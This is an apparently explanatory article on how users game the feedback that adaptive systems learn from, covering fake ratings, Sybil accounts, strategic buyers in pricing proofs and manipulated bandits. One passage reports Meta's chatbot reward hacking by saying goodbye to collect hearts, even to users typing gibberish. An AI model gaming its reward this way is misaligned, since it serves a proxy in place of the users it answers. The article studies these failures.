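# When users game the reward signal that an AI system learns from

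## How a system learns from its users, and how they can game it

Many AI systems keep learning after release. A video app chooses the next clip based on what a viewer watched before. An online shop moves highly rated products up the page, and a chatbot company trains its next model on people's reactions to the last one. Software that changes its decisions based on data from its users is called an adaptive system. It depends on a reward channel, the route by which it receives the signal it is trained to increase, such as ratings, clicks or purchases.

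Users can notice that a system learns from their behaviour and try to game it. Gaming means acting to get a reward or a better decision without doing or being what the designers meant to reward. For example, a seller who gives his own product five stars is gaming a shop's ratings. If the shop's ranking software then learns from those stars, it learns from behaviour that someone staged for it. The ranking may or may not get worse as a result, though people often treat gaming and a worse ranking as the same thing.

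### The feedback loop

The learning goes round in five steps:

1. The system acts. It shows a video, ranks a product or answers a question.
2. The user responds by watching, skipping, buying, rating or leaving.
3. Software turns the response into a number.
4. The number enters an update of the system. Data that get this far are the training signal; a filter may discard the rest.
5. The updated system meets the same users, who now respond to the new version.

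Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe one full turn of this loop at Meta, on the company's Meta AI chatbot. Users could press on an answer and leave a heart. The team recorded a heart as 1 and its absence as 0, and used a million such examples to train a reward model, a second network that estimates how likely an answer is to get a heart. They then trained the chatbot to write answers that score well on that estimate, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and put the result in front of users again. The version with the most weight on hearts collected 28% more of them than the version with none. (The coding tool Cursor runs a live loop of this sort too.)

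Users hearted only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages in ordinary use, so the team raised the share of hearted answers in the reward model's training data to 10%. That makes sense when the signal is so sparse, but it also made any insincere hearts in the sample about a hundred times as common in the training data as in ordinary use.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, write the loop as a repeated game between a platform and one user. The platform has several candidate models of the user and a probability for each. At every turn $t$ it makes a proposition $Z_t$ (a video, say), records the user's behaviour $B_t$, and revises the probability $\mu_t$ of each model $\hat q_i$ by Bayes' rule:

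$$\mu_{t+1}(\hat q_i) = \frac{\mu_t(\hat q_i)\,\hat q_i(B_t \mid Z_t)}{\sum_j \mu_t(\hat q_j)\,\hat q_j(B_t \mid Z_t)}$$

The system gives more weight to models of the user that predicted what the user just did, and less to those that did not. Suppose a video app starts with two equally likely models of a user, a cat lover who skips 20% of cat videos and an indifferent viewer who skips 80%. One skipped cat video lowers the probability of "cat lover" from 50% to 20%, and a second lowers it to about 6%.

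That inference is sound if the viewer is a truthful user, whose behaviour reflects only present preferences, as most learning algorithms assume. But the log would look the same for a viewer who likes cats and skips because watching two cat videos last week led the system to show fifty more. This viewer is a strategic user, who chooses present behaviour partly for its effect on what the system does later.

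Explicit feedback consists of ratings that users give on purpose, such as stars, thumbs or clicks on a "Not interested" button. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as viewing time or a purchase, that the system treats as a rating. By this definition Meta's hearts are explicit, although Han and colleagues call them implicit. Implicit feedback is more plentiful than explicit feedback but noisier, according to *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025).

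The line between explicit and implicit feedback has blurred for users who know how feeds work. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty described ignoring or swiping past posts on purpose to change their feed, which the paper calls "intentional implicit feedback". Almost as many did this as used the "Not interested" button, which 21 mentioned. The sample was small and mostly under 26, so these counts don't reliably show how common the habit is. But the interviews do show that users can swipe past a post to influence the recommender, which treats the swipe as unguarded behaviour.

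### False ratings, staged behaviour and Sybil accounts

The simplest way to corrupt the signal is to submit a false rating, as when a seller praises his own goods or gives a rival one star. This takes a few seconds and works on systems that learn from explicit feedback.

Users can also game implicit feedback by staging their behaviour. A musician might leave his own song playing on mute all night so that a streaming service counts the hours. Ordinary listeners do this too, for milder reasons. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that followed an experiment with a custom music player. Some people said they ignore content they like so as not to get too much of it, keep separate accounts for different moods, or browse in "Incognito" mode to leave no trace. A platform that finds its "like" button unreliable can switch to something users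 guard less, such as how long they linger on a post. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect this to work until users find out and start to manage their scrolling as well.

Sybil accounts are accounts that one person runs while posing as many users. They multiply false ratings and staged behaviour, and they defeat the safeguard of one vote per account. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, calls the combination of fake accounts and false feedback a "shilling attack", in which someone injects fake profiles with ratings, reviews or likes to push an item up or down. Some of these profiles imitate real users closely enough to evade software that looks for anomalies. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, in peer-to-peer networks without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under assumptions he considered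 extreme and unrealistic.

### Twenty ratings from one person

Suppose a shop lists kettles by average rating. Kettle A has 40 honest ratings that average 4.2 stars, and Kettle B has 10 that average 3.0. If B's seller adds one five-star rating, B's average rises to (30 + 5) / 11, or about 3.2, and B stays below A. If the seller adds twenty five-star ratings from twenty accounts instead, B's average rises to (30 + 100) / 30, or about 4.3, and B goes to the top of the list.

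The more honest ratings B already has, the less effective this is. If B had started with 14 honest ratings at the same average, it would have ended just below A. The seller can do better by splitting his fake ratings between A and B. Ten five-star ratings for B raise it to 4.0, and ten one-star ratings for A lower it to about 3.6. This split puts B ahead even if it starts with 25 honest ratings.

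The calculation so far treats the votes as fixed, but in a real shop the ranking also affects which kettles people buy and rate next. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated that effect with 50 items. One malicious reviewer posts just two ratings, the highest possible for the worst item and the lowest possible for the best. Later users rate honestly, but they choose what to rate partly by the displayed averages, which the two ratings have distorted. When items had no earlier reviews, the two ratings clearly reduced the accuracy of the averages and could move the worst item up many places. When every item already had five or ten honest reviews, they added almost no error. A minority of contrarians, who seek out low-rated items, also reduced the damage, and most of the benefit was reached by the time they made up 10% of later users.

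The simulation has one attacker, who acts once, at the start. Stopping someone with twenty accounts would presumably take more honest reviews. Fujisaki and Yang also report that falsely rating many items at once did less harm than the two well-chosen ratings, but they defer the supporting comparisons to a later supplement.

### What resembles gaming

Users can also mislead the system without meaning to. They may click by accident or buy a gift for someone with quite different tastes. Gaming produces errors that favour one seller and multiply when the prize grows. There's no particular reason for unintentional errors to do either, because nobody is trying to gain anything by them.

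In reward hacking, the AI system itself finds a way to score well without doing the intended task, as the Meta chatbot did. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained hardest on hearts used "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The users whose hearts taught it to do this were sincere. Han and colleagues note that user feedback is "occasionally adversarial", but adversarial feedback isn't needed to explain the goodbyes. So when a system gets worse after learning from users, that is weak evidence that they gamed it.

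Outsiders who alter stored data bypass the reward channel, for example by breaking into a database or changing a dataset before a company downloads it. The US standards agency, NIST, uses the term *training data control* for an attacker's control of some or all of a model's training data. The more common term, data poisoning, means supplying misleading data to change what a model learns. Both terms are broad enough to include a determined owner of Sybil accounts, but the distinction between intruders and users matters in practice because better database security stops an intruder but not a customer who submits misleading kettle ratings in the usual way.

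Openly steering a feed is close to gaming it, but it isn't gaming in the sense above, because the feed's designers want to find out what people wish to see. The viewer who skips cat videos to keep them from flooding his feed misrepresents his taste but accurately signals what he wants to see next. Watching the video would show that he enjoyed it, but not how many more he wants. One of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had moved on from the anime "Haikyuu!!" but kept being shown its merchandise, even after she searched for the new series she preferred. When passive observation lags behind a user's interests like this, deliberate signals can supply the missing information. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry show that, for a fixed algorithm, strategic behaviour can raise the platform's payoff when its interests and the user's are close enough.

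Strategic behavior can still cause problems for the platform. The data describe how the user behaves under one particular algorithm, and they mislead anyone who uses them elsewhere. If the video company uses skips to decide who sees cat food advertisements, it will leave out a man who has three cats but skips cat videos. Cen and colleagues also construct a case in which a richer set of user models, normally an improvement, lowers the platform's payoff because the users are strategic.

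### Goodhart's law

The best-known general statement of the problem comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, a kettle's average star rating is a fair guide to its quality until sellers' incomes depend on the rating. For a system that learns, the law leaves out who moves the measure, how difficult that is, and whether the system retrains on the result.

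*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal when people optimize for it. Selecting hard on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Pushing a measure to extremes can create conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A regulator who intervenes can break the causal link between measure and goal. None of these three requires anyone to cheat. The fourth mechanism, called adversarial, is the only one in which other people with their own goals cause the failure, and it includes gaming by users.

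*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who face a published scoring formula and can fake each input at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the faking, a person inflates an input by $\beta/c$, where $\beta$ is the input's weight in the formula and $c$ is a cost parameter, and the score rises by $\beta^2/c$. Doubling the weight quadruples this distortion in the score, and doubling the cost parameter halves it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya, with 1,557 participants, that measured such costs by paying people to change how they used their phones. Outgoing calls and texts were cheaper to fake than incoming ones, presumably because an incoming call needs somebody else to make it.

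Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the training data are clean and that people start faking only afterwards. Faking then distorts the formula's predictions, but the formula is never trained on faked data, and a statistician who knows how hard it is to fake the data can correct for the distortion in advance. With retraining, each new set of weights changes what is worth faking, and people adjust again. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining could perform poorly and take a long time to settle, or never settle. But under some settings manipulation improved predictions, because people's willingness to manipulate revealed something relevant about them that wasn't in the other data.

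### A three-step test

A claim that users have corrupted a learning system contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Did people game the reward?
2. Did the gamed data enter training?
3. Did the trained system get worse?

To show that people gamed a reward, an investigator needs some reason to think their behaviour was insincere. Comparing people who stood to gain with people who did not provides about the best evidence available. Whether the gamed data entered training depends on the pipeline. The kettle shop may have deleted the twenty ratings, or it may rank products by returns and ignore stars. To judge the effect on the trained system, the investigator needs to compare it with one that learned without the gamed data, and to use a different measure from the gamed one, because gaming will have raised that score.

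The first two do not automatically lead to harm. If kettle B was actually the better kettle and happened to get ten harsh reviewers, the seller's fraud improved the ranking. More generally, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or actually harmful depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare.

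Most evidence covers only part of the test. Fujisaki and Yang assume the gaming, add it to the data themselves and measure the damage, so their simulation doesn't show how often real reviewers try it. Meta used user reactions in training and its chatbot picked up a bad habit, but there is no sign that users caused this by gaming the system.

Many reward schemes don't learn from their users. An airline that gives a point for every dollar spent, or a game that gives a token for every win, applies a rule that its staff wrote in advance. People game these schemes with sham purchases and bots, which loses the operator money but doesn't change the rule. Records from these schemes are evidence of how readily, and on what scale, people game a reward when real money is on offer, but not of gamed data entering training or a trained system getting worse, unless the operator later trains a model on those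 records.

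## Proofs about one customer who keeps coming back

A shop that sets its price by watching one regular customer is about the simplest system that learns from its users. It's simple enough that mathematicians can prove how much the seller must lose to a customer who pretends to want the goods less than she does. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) gave the problem its standard form in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*. They had ad exchanges in mind, the automated markets where websites sell advertising space as each page loads. Many of those auctions attract a single bidder, so only the seller's minimum keeps the price up.

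In the model, a seller offers the same buyer one item per round for $T$ rounds:

1. The seller posts a price $p_t$ between 0 and 1.
2. The buyer, who knows that the item is worth $v_t$ to her, buys ($a_t = 1$) or refuses ($a_t = 0$).
3. The seller earns $a_t p_t$, and the buyer gains a surplus of $a_t(v_t - p_t)$.
4. The seller picks the next price from the record of past prices and answers. He never sees $v_t$.

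The seller announces his pricing algorithm before the first round, and the buyer then chooses the strategy that earns her the most against it. The algorithm has access to all her answers, so gamed data reach it by assumption. The proofs therefore concern how much revenue the seller loses.

### How an ordinary learner fails

This problem seems suited to a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one option (here, a price), sees only that option's reward, and balances trying options against using the best so far. The usual guarantee for such algorithms limits regret, which is how much reward the learner loses compared with always choosing the single best option.

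Suppose each item is worth 0.80 to the buyer and there are 1,000 rounds. A truthful buyer accepts any price up to 0.80. A good bandit algorithm learns to charge close to that, so revenue approaches 800 and the buyer ends up with almost no surplus.

Now suppose she refuses every price above 0.10, so the seller can earn at most 100. If the algorithm tries prices she refuses for 100 rounds and then sells at 0.10 for the other 900, the seller earns 90 and she gains 900 × 0.70, or 630. His regret, the usual measure of performance, is only 10, because the best fixed price given her answers was 0.10, which would have earned 100. The guarantee holds, but it is useless to him because it takes her answers as given. A better bandit algorithm would make things worse, since it would drop to 0.10 sooner.

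Amin and colleagues therefore measure the loss against what the seller could have earned from a truthful buyer. They call this strategic regret:

$$\text{strategic regret} = T\,p^{*}\Pr(v \ge p^{*}) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t p_t\Big]$$

Here $p^{*}$ is the fixed price that earns the most from a truthful buyer. If her value never changes, $p^{*}$ equals $v$ and the first term is $Tv$. In the example, the strategic regret is 800 − 90 = 710. A seller's algorithm counts as successful if its strategic regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

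### Why patience matters

The buyer's trick has a price: she goes without the goods for 100 rounds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much she cares about later rounds. The model multiplies her surplus in round $t$ by a discount factor $\gamma_t$, which is at most 1 and never rises. The sum of these factors is the buyer's horizon:

$$T_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t$$

If each round counts for 90% of the one before, the horizon is almost exactly 10. A steady surplus throughout the game is worth the same to this buyer as ten undiscounted rounds of it. Surplus that starts after 100 rounds hardly counts, because 0.9 to the power of 100 is about 0.00003. A fully patient buyer has a horizon of $T$.

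In this model, the buyer discounts future gains but the seller doesn't. Amin and colleagues defend this difference with examples from advertising. An advertiser wants to reach people who looked at its product yesterday, and space to promote a film is nearly worthless long after the release, but the website that sells the space can wait for its money.

### Monotone and Phased

In this literature, a buyer lies when she refuses a price below her value. Monotone, the first of two algorithms that Amin and colleagues propose, is for a buyer whose value stays fixed. The seller starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by a number $\beta$, slightly below 1, after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price stays where it is. Amin and colleagues set $\beta = \sqrt{T}/(1+\sqrt{T})$, so a refusal lowers the price by about 3% in a game of 1,000 rounds and by 0.1% in a game of a million. With each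 lie, the buyer gives up a whole round's purchase for only a small discount.

The buyer with a value of 0.80 has a horizon of 10, and the game runs for 1,000 rounds. If she were honest, she would start buying in round 9, when the price reaches 0.78. Her best strategy is to refuse seven more times and start in round 16, at about 0.63. The seller then earns roughly 617 instead of 800. She still lies, but she can't push the price anywhere near 0.10.

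The proof gives a ceiling on the loss for any fixed value:

$$\text{strategic regret} \le \sqrt{T}\left(4vT_\gamma + 2v\log\frac{1}{v}\right) + v$$

With a value of 0.80, a horizon of 10 and 1,000 rounds, the theorem's upper bound on the seller's lost revenue is 1,024. This exceeds the 800 he could have earned, so the bound is uninformative at this scale. At 1,000,000 rounds the bound is about 32,400, or 4% of the 800,000 he could have earned. Even this bound is loose, because the buyer's best reply costs the seller about 1%.

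Phased handles a buyer whose value varies from round to round, as an advertiser's might with each visitor to a page. The seller works with a finite list of prices and divides time into phases, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each phase he explores by offering every price for the same number of rounds and counting acceptances. For the rest of the phase he charges the price that brought in the most revenue during exploration.

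With eight prices and the exploration setting $\alpha$ at one half, a phase of 1,024 rounds has 32 test rounds for each price. The seller therefore explores for 256 rounds and charges the winning price for the other 768. In those 768 rounds the buyer has no reason to lie, because the seller ignores her answers. During exploration she might lie to make a low price win, but one refusal among 32 hardly changes the count. She has to keep refusing goods she wants, and the lower price comes later, when it is worth less to her. Exploration therefore discourages an impatient buyer from lying, in addition to its usual purpose of gathering accurate data.

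The strategic regret of Phased grows roughly as $T^{\alpha} + T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$. With a higher $\alpha$, the seller explores more, which loses more revenue but protects against more patient buyers. The proof also requires demand to change smoothly with price. If two nearly equal prices brought in very different revenue, the buyer could steer the seller to the worse one at almost no cost to herself.

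Both algorithms work by being slow to use what the buyer reveals. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this into a general recipe. If the learner waits $D$ rounds before using an answer, and each round counts for $\gamma$ times the one before, a rational buyer will never sacrifice more than

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

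in a single round to influence the future. (They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.) With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds limits the sacrifice to about 0.05 and a delay of 100 rounds to less than 0.0003. The buyer becomes nearly truthful, and the learner only has to tolerate small errors. The cost is that it also learns more slowly from honest buyers.

### The limit on every seller

Delay doesn't help the seller against a buyer who is willing to wait. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any seller algorithm, there is some buyer value at which the strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$. When the horizon $T_\gamma$ is 10, this bound is less than the price of one item. For a fully patient buyer it is $T/12$, so the loss grows in proportion to time and the average loss per round never falls to zero.

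The proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale. For any seller algorithm, it assumes that buyers of every possible value play their best against it. Each value then has a record of how often the buyer faces each price and whether she buys, with later rounds weighted less. In the single sale, the buyer declares a value and the seller draws a price and an outcome from the matching record. She has no reason to lie, because if another value's record suited her better, she would already have played that way in the repeated game. But in any single sale where honesty is the buyer's best policy, the seller falls at least a twelfth short of collecting the full value from at least one kind of buyer. That shortfall carries over to the repeated game, multiplied by the horizon.

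The underlying difficulty is that a buyer who values the item at 0.80 can always imitate one who values it at 0.20. If the seller is willing to sell to the second buyer at 0.20, he has to either sell to the first for less than 0.80 or refuse some sales to the second.

The limit applies more to using information than to collecting it. A seller who posts random prices and never adjusts them gets honest answers, because they don't affect later prices, and soon has a good estimate of the buyer's value. Once the seller announces that he will act on the estimate, a patient buyer has a reason to distort it.

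### Faster searches

Monotone is slow because it lowers its price gradually from the top. Binary search, which starts at 0.50 and halves the range after each answer, is faster, but one lie can ruin it. If the 0.80 buyer refuses 0.50 once, every later price is below 0.50. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) prove in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that any method that, like Monotone, only lowers its price until the first acceptance and then keeps it there has a loss that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even against some truthful buyers.

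Their remedy starts from a fast search that Kleinberg and Leighton designed for honest buyers. The seller raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then narrows the range to the last step, squares the step size and repeats. If an honest buyer values the item at 0.80, the seller tries 0.50 (yes), 1.00 (no), 0.75 (yes), 1.00 (no) and 0.8125 (no). After these five answers, he knows that her value is between 0.75 and 0.8125.

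Mohri and Muñoz Medina penalize a strategic buyer's refusals by having the seller repeat the refused price for $r$ rounds before lowering it. A buyer who refuses a price he would be willing to pay, hoping for a lower one, must go without the good for all of those rounds. Their upper bound on the seller's loss depends on $r$, and a seller who knows the buyer's discount factor can choose the $r$ that minimizes this bound. The table applies their formula and the Monotone results to the 0.80 buyer with a horizon of 10.

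| Loss to the seller | 1,000 rounds (800 at stake) | 1,000,000 rounds (800,000 at stake) |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, proved ceiling | 1,024 | about 32,400 |
| Monotone, buyer's best reply | about 183 | about 7,900 |
| Search with penalties, proved ceiling | about 253 | about 610 |

The best $r$ is about 52 in the shorter game and 116 in the longer one. The comparison slightly favors the search, because Monotone can be set without knowing how patient the buyer is. But in simulations by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, the search also beat Monotone when both were set without that knowledge.

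*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) gives a pricing algorithm whose losses against an impatient buyer grow as $\log\log T$, the best possible rate for posted prices. This growth is very slow, since squaring the number of rounds adds only a constant. The seller doesn't need to know how long the game will last, which is realistic because customers rarely say when they'll stop coming. Without that knowledge, sellers who never again ask more than a refused price lose in proportion to time, even if they use penalty rounds. The seller therefore has to be willing to go above a refused price, and Drutsa's new algorithm does this by never lowering its price.

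A seller can do better still by offering a choice. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026), the seller posts two options each round, a full item and a cheaper partial one, such as a lower tier of service. Suppose the buyer accepted 0.50 in the opening phase, and the seller now offers the full item for 0.57 or three eighths of it for 0.14. The 0.80 buyer gains about 0.23 from the full item and 0.16 from the partial one, while a buyer who values the full item below about 0.69 would prefer the partial one. The menu stays the same for a whole phase, and if the buyer switches options during the phase, the seller never sells to her again. The loss is then at most a constant times the buyer's horizon, however long the game. Zuo proves that the limit found by Amin and colleagues applies to menus too, so only the constant can be improved. Asking the buyer what the item is worth to her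 doesn't help either, because for any scheme that gets honest reports, there is a sequence of menus that earns at least as much.

### Which assumptions matter

All of these results assume that the buyer knows the pricing algorithm. Mohri and Muñoz Medina defend this assumption as standard in auction theory and realistic for ad exchanges. It doesn't fit search advertising very well. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency*, a US federal judge found that Google had used internal "pricing knobs" to raise ad prices by 5% to 15% at a time. Advertisers noticed the higher costs but couldn't tell the changes from ordinary fluctuations. The judge ordered Google to disclose auction changes that could raise advertisers' costs. A buyer who doesn't know the algorithm will find it hard to compute a perfect strategy, but can still guess that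 refusing high prices may bring lower ones.

The assumption of a single buyer is more important. If a new customer arrives each round and never returns, she has no future price to influence, and the scheme is strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by misreporting. A group of returning buyers is harder to handle. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) extends strategic regret to several bidders, each with beliefs about the others. Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, give the example of a bakery that buys milk every day and underbids for a few days to bring the price down. Their seller takes sealed bids and learns only from rounds that he picks in secret, so a single bid has little influence. He also occasionally posts a random price, which makes a false bid risky because bidding too low may miss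 a good deal and bidding too high may make the buyer overpay.

Huh and Kandasamy's guarantee covers every Nash equilibrium, that is, every situation in which no buyer could do better by changing her strategy alone. Earlier guarantees for several buyers might hold in some equilibria and fail in others. But the new one allows a loss in proportion to time, at a rate $\varepsilon$ that the seller chooses, and the computing time grows as $T/\varepsilon$ to a power on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that power is around 100, so the result establishes that robust learning is possible without supplying a pricing program that anyone could run. (When a learner pools feedback from many people who can each falsify it, the relevant theory is that of bandits with manipulated rewards.)

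Real buyers don't optimise exactly. The method of Haghtalab and colleagues tolerates any answer within $\varepsilon$ of the buyer's best, but it offers no protection against a buyer who is confused. Zuo's menus leave much less room for error, because a customer who clicks the wrong option once can never buy again. No sensible shop would carry out that threat, and it stops working if customers know this.

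The results depend most on the remaining assumption, that the seller is more patient than the buyer. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, work out what happens without it, for a seller who knows how values are distributed among buyers but not the value of the one he faces. If both are equally patient, he can't do better, even by adjusting prices to her answers, than to always charge the price that would earn the most in a single sale. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that price is 0.50. If the buyer is more patient, he does better with a "big deal", in which she pays for everything in the first round or gets nothing. Adjusting prices to her answers earns him more only when she is less patient, and the best way to do so has no simple formula.

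This may be specific to pricing. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, study a wider class of repeated games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower with private information responds, as when a security agency sets patrols and an attacker picks a target. They keep both sides equally patient and the follower fully strategic. When payoffs are random, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. They conclude that pricing is an anomaly. That is encouraging for designers of other learning systems, but real payoffs aren't random. In a sale, the seller loses every cent the buyer saves, and people have the most reason to cheat in systems with such a direct conflict.

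Some recent work studies faked personal details instead of the lone buyer's refusals. The price depends on facts about the customer, some of which she reports herself and can falsify at a cost. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a seller who ignores this has a loss that grows in proportion to time, however much data he collects, while a seller who corrects for it can reduce the growth to $\sqrt{T}$. The correction depends on how costly the details are to fake, which a seller seldom knows. In *SALE* (2026), the seller estimates this cost from customers who come back. Repeat customers cause the trouble in the model of Amin and colleagues, but they are useful here because they reveal how people misreport. Over 204,600 simulated rounds, with buyers who behaved exactly as the theory assumes, this method cut the loss by 17% to 21% compared with one rival method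 and by about half compared with another.

### Strategic bidding in search advertising

Both Amin and colleagues and Mohri and Muñoz Medina cite Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, as evidence that buyers in real markets behave like this. Edelman and Ostrovsky obtained bids from June 2002 to June 2003 in 1,000 of the busiest keyword markets at Overture, a search-advertising company that Yahoo later bought. Advertisers there bid for the top position beside the search results and generally paid what they bid for each click.

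Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the price passes $0.60. The first then drops his bid to the minimum of $0.05, since he can only get second place anyway. The second lowers his to $0.06, and they start outbidding each other again. On a chart, the bids form a sawtooth pattern, which Edelman and Ostrovsky found for most keywords most of the time. Software made many of these bid changes, and Overture itself supplied a tool that adjusted bids automatically.

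Edelman and Ostrovsky also estimated what Overture would have earned from a strategyproof auction, in which each advertiser pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Revenue would have been about 7% higher for keywords with at least ten bidders on average, but 34% lower on average across all keywords. These estimates are lower bounds, because they take each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its true value, which may have been higher. Still, they support a claim of lost revenue only for the popular keywords, so Amin and colleagues are too sweeping when they cite the paper as showing that strategic bidding hurts the seller's revenue.

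The behaviour outlasted Overture's original rules. In spring 2005 Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo every seven minutes for almost two weeks. The median stay at the top was 14 minutes on both sites. Changes in the value of a click could not explain such short stays, but Edelman and Ostrovsky saw only the rankings, not the bids, so a technical cause remains possible. Gabbard, Kulesza and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search*, found further signs of strategy in auction prices. Bidders engaged in "jamming", or bidding just below a rival to make him pay more, significantly more often than if they had chosen their bids independently.

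These advertisers were gaming one another under fixed auction rules. Neither paper shows an advertiser bidding low to teach a pricing algorithm that its clicks were worth less. The records do show that commercial buyers watch prices closely and will automate a strategy when it is profitable, which makes the strategic buyer in the theorems more believable. A randomised discount experiment at Alibaba comes closer to testing whether customers act to change what a seller offers them later.

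## Proofs about feedback pooled from many people

A system that pools feedback from many people can check each person's answers against the others', which a seller with only one regular customer cannot do. The honest majority can often outweigh one person who lies, but the liar's remaining influence depends largely on the rule that combines the reports.

### Averages and medians

Suppose a canteen asks ten people how hot its curry should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and cooks to the average. Nine people want a 5 and answer 5. The tenth wants a 6. If she answers honestly, the average is 5.1, but if she answers 10, it rises to 5.5, which is closer to what she wants. If the canteen used the median (the middle answer when the answers are sorted), the curry would be a 5 either way.

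Someone who wants hotter curry than the median can move it only by answering below it, which makes the curry milder. The reverse holds for someone who wants milder curry. Nobody gains by lying, so the rule is strategyproof, as long as each person has one favourite value and likes the result less the further it moves from there. (With an even number of people, the canteen has to use one of the two middle answers, because people can shift the midpoint by exaggerating.)

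The median doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. If six people want a 5 and four want a 10, the median is 5 and the average is 7. The median also relies on each person having only one vote. If the woman who wants a 6 had ten accounts, she would cast 10 of the 19 votes and the median would be 6.

The other nine people can bring the average back to 5 by misreporting too, each answering about 4.4. The curry then comes out right, but all ten answers in the log are false, so another system trained on that log will underestimate how spicy most of these people like their curry.

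### Restaurants that buy better ratings

Bandit algorithms also pool feedback, since they pick options according to the rewards many users report. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies the case where the options are businesses that want to be picked. In its example, an app recommends one restaurant to each user and learns from the ratings. A restaurant can offer discounts or free dishes to raise its ratings. The manipulators in this line of research are usually sellers or workers who want good ratings, not the customers who give them.

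In the model, restaurant $i$ can add to its own rating whenever the app picks it, up to a total budget $B_i$, and it tries to get as many visits as possible. The app sees only the inflated ratings. Feng and colleagues measure its regret in true quality, much as strategic regret measures a seller's loss against an honest buyer. For UCB, a common algorithm that picks the option with the highest average plus a bonus for options it has seldom tried, they prove that each restaurant $i$ other than the best one adds at most this much to the regret:

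$$1 + 3\Delta_i + \max\left\{\frac{81\sigma^2 \ln T}{\Delta_i},\ 3B_i\right\}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much worse restaurant $i$ is on average than the best one, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the ratings, and $T$ is the number of rounds. The bound on the total regret is the sum of these amounts. Two other standard algorithms, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, have a bound of the same order. With $K$ restaurants and a combined budget of $B$, this bound is $O(\max\{B, K\ln T\})$.

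The loss stays near the budget because each new visit dilutes the fake part of the average. Suppose a restaurant is truly half a star worse than the best one and can inflate its ratings by ten stars in total. After $n$ visits, its average is too high by $10/n$. Ignoring noise, it stays ahead until the twentieth visit, when the inflation has shrunk to half a star. Diners lose half a star on each of those twenty visits, or ten stars in total.

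A restaurant facing UCB does best to use its whole budget on the first visit, whatever its rivals do. Feng and colleagues prove that if every restaurant does this, the damage matches the upper bound up to a constant, so the bound can't be improved much. For the other two algorithms, they prove that the same strategy does comparable damage, but not that it is the restaurants' best one.

These guarantees are useful only when budgets are small compared with the number of rounds. If a restaurant can afford to give every tenth customer a free dish, year after year, its budget grows in proportion to time, and so does the bound on the app's loss.

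They also assume that nobody lowers the best restaurant's ratings. An attacker who can do that needs a budget of only about $\ln T$, which is about 14 when $T$ is a million, to make UCB or ε-greedy lose in proportion to $T$. The attack works because an underrated restaurant gets no visits, and so no new ratings to correct the error, whereas an overrated one attracts visits that reveal its true quality. The kettle seller who gave his rival one-star ratings was also lowering a competitor's ratings, so Feng and colleagues' theorem doesn't limit what he can do.

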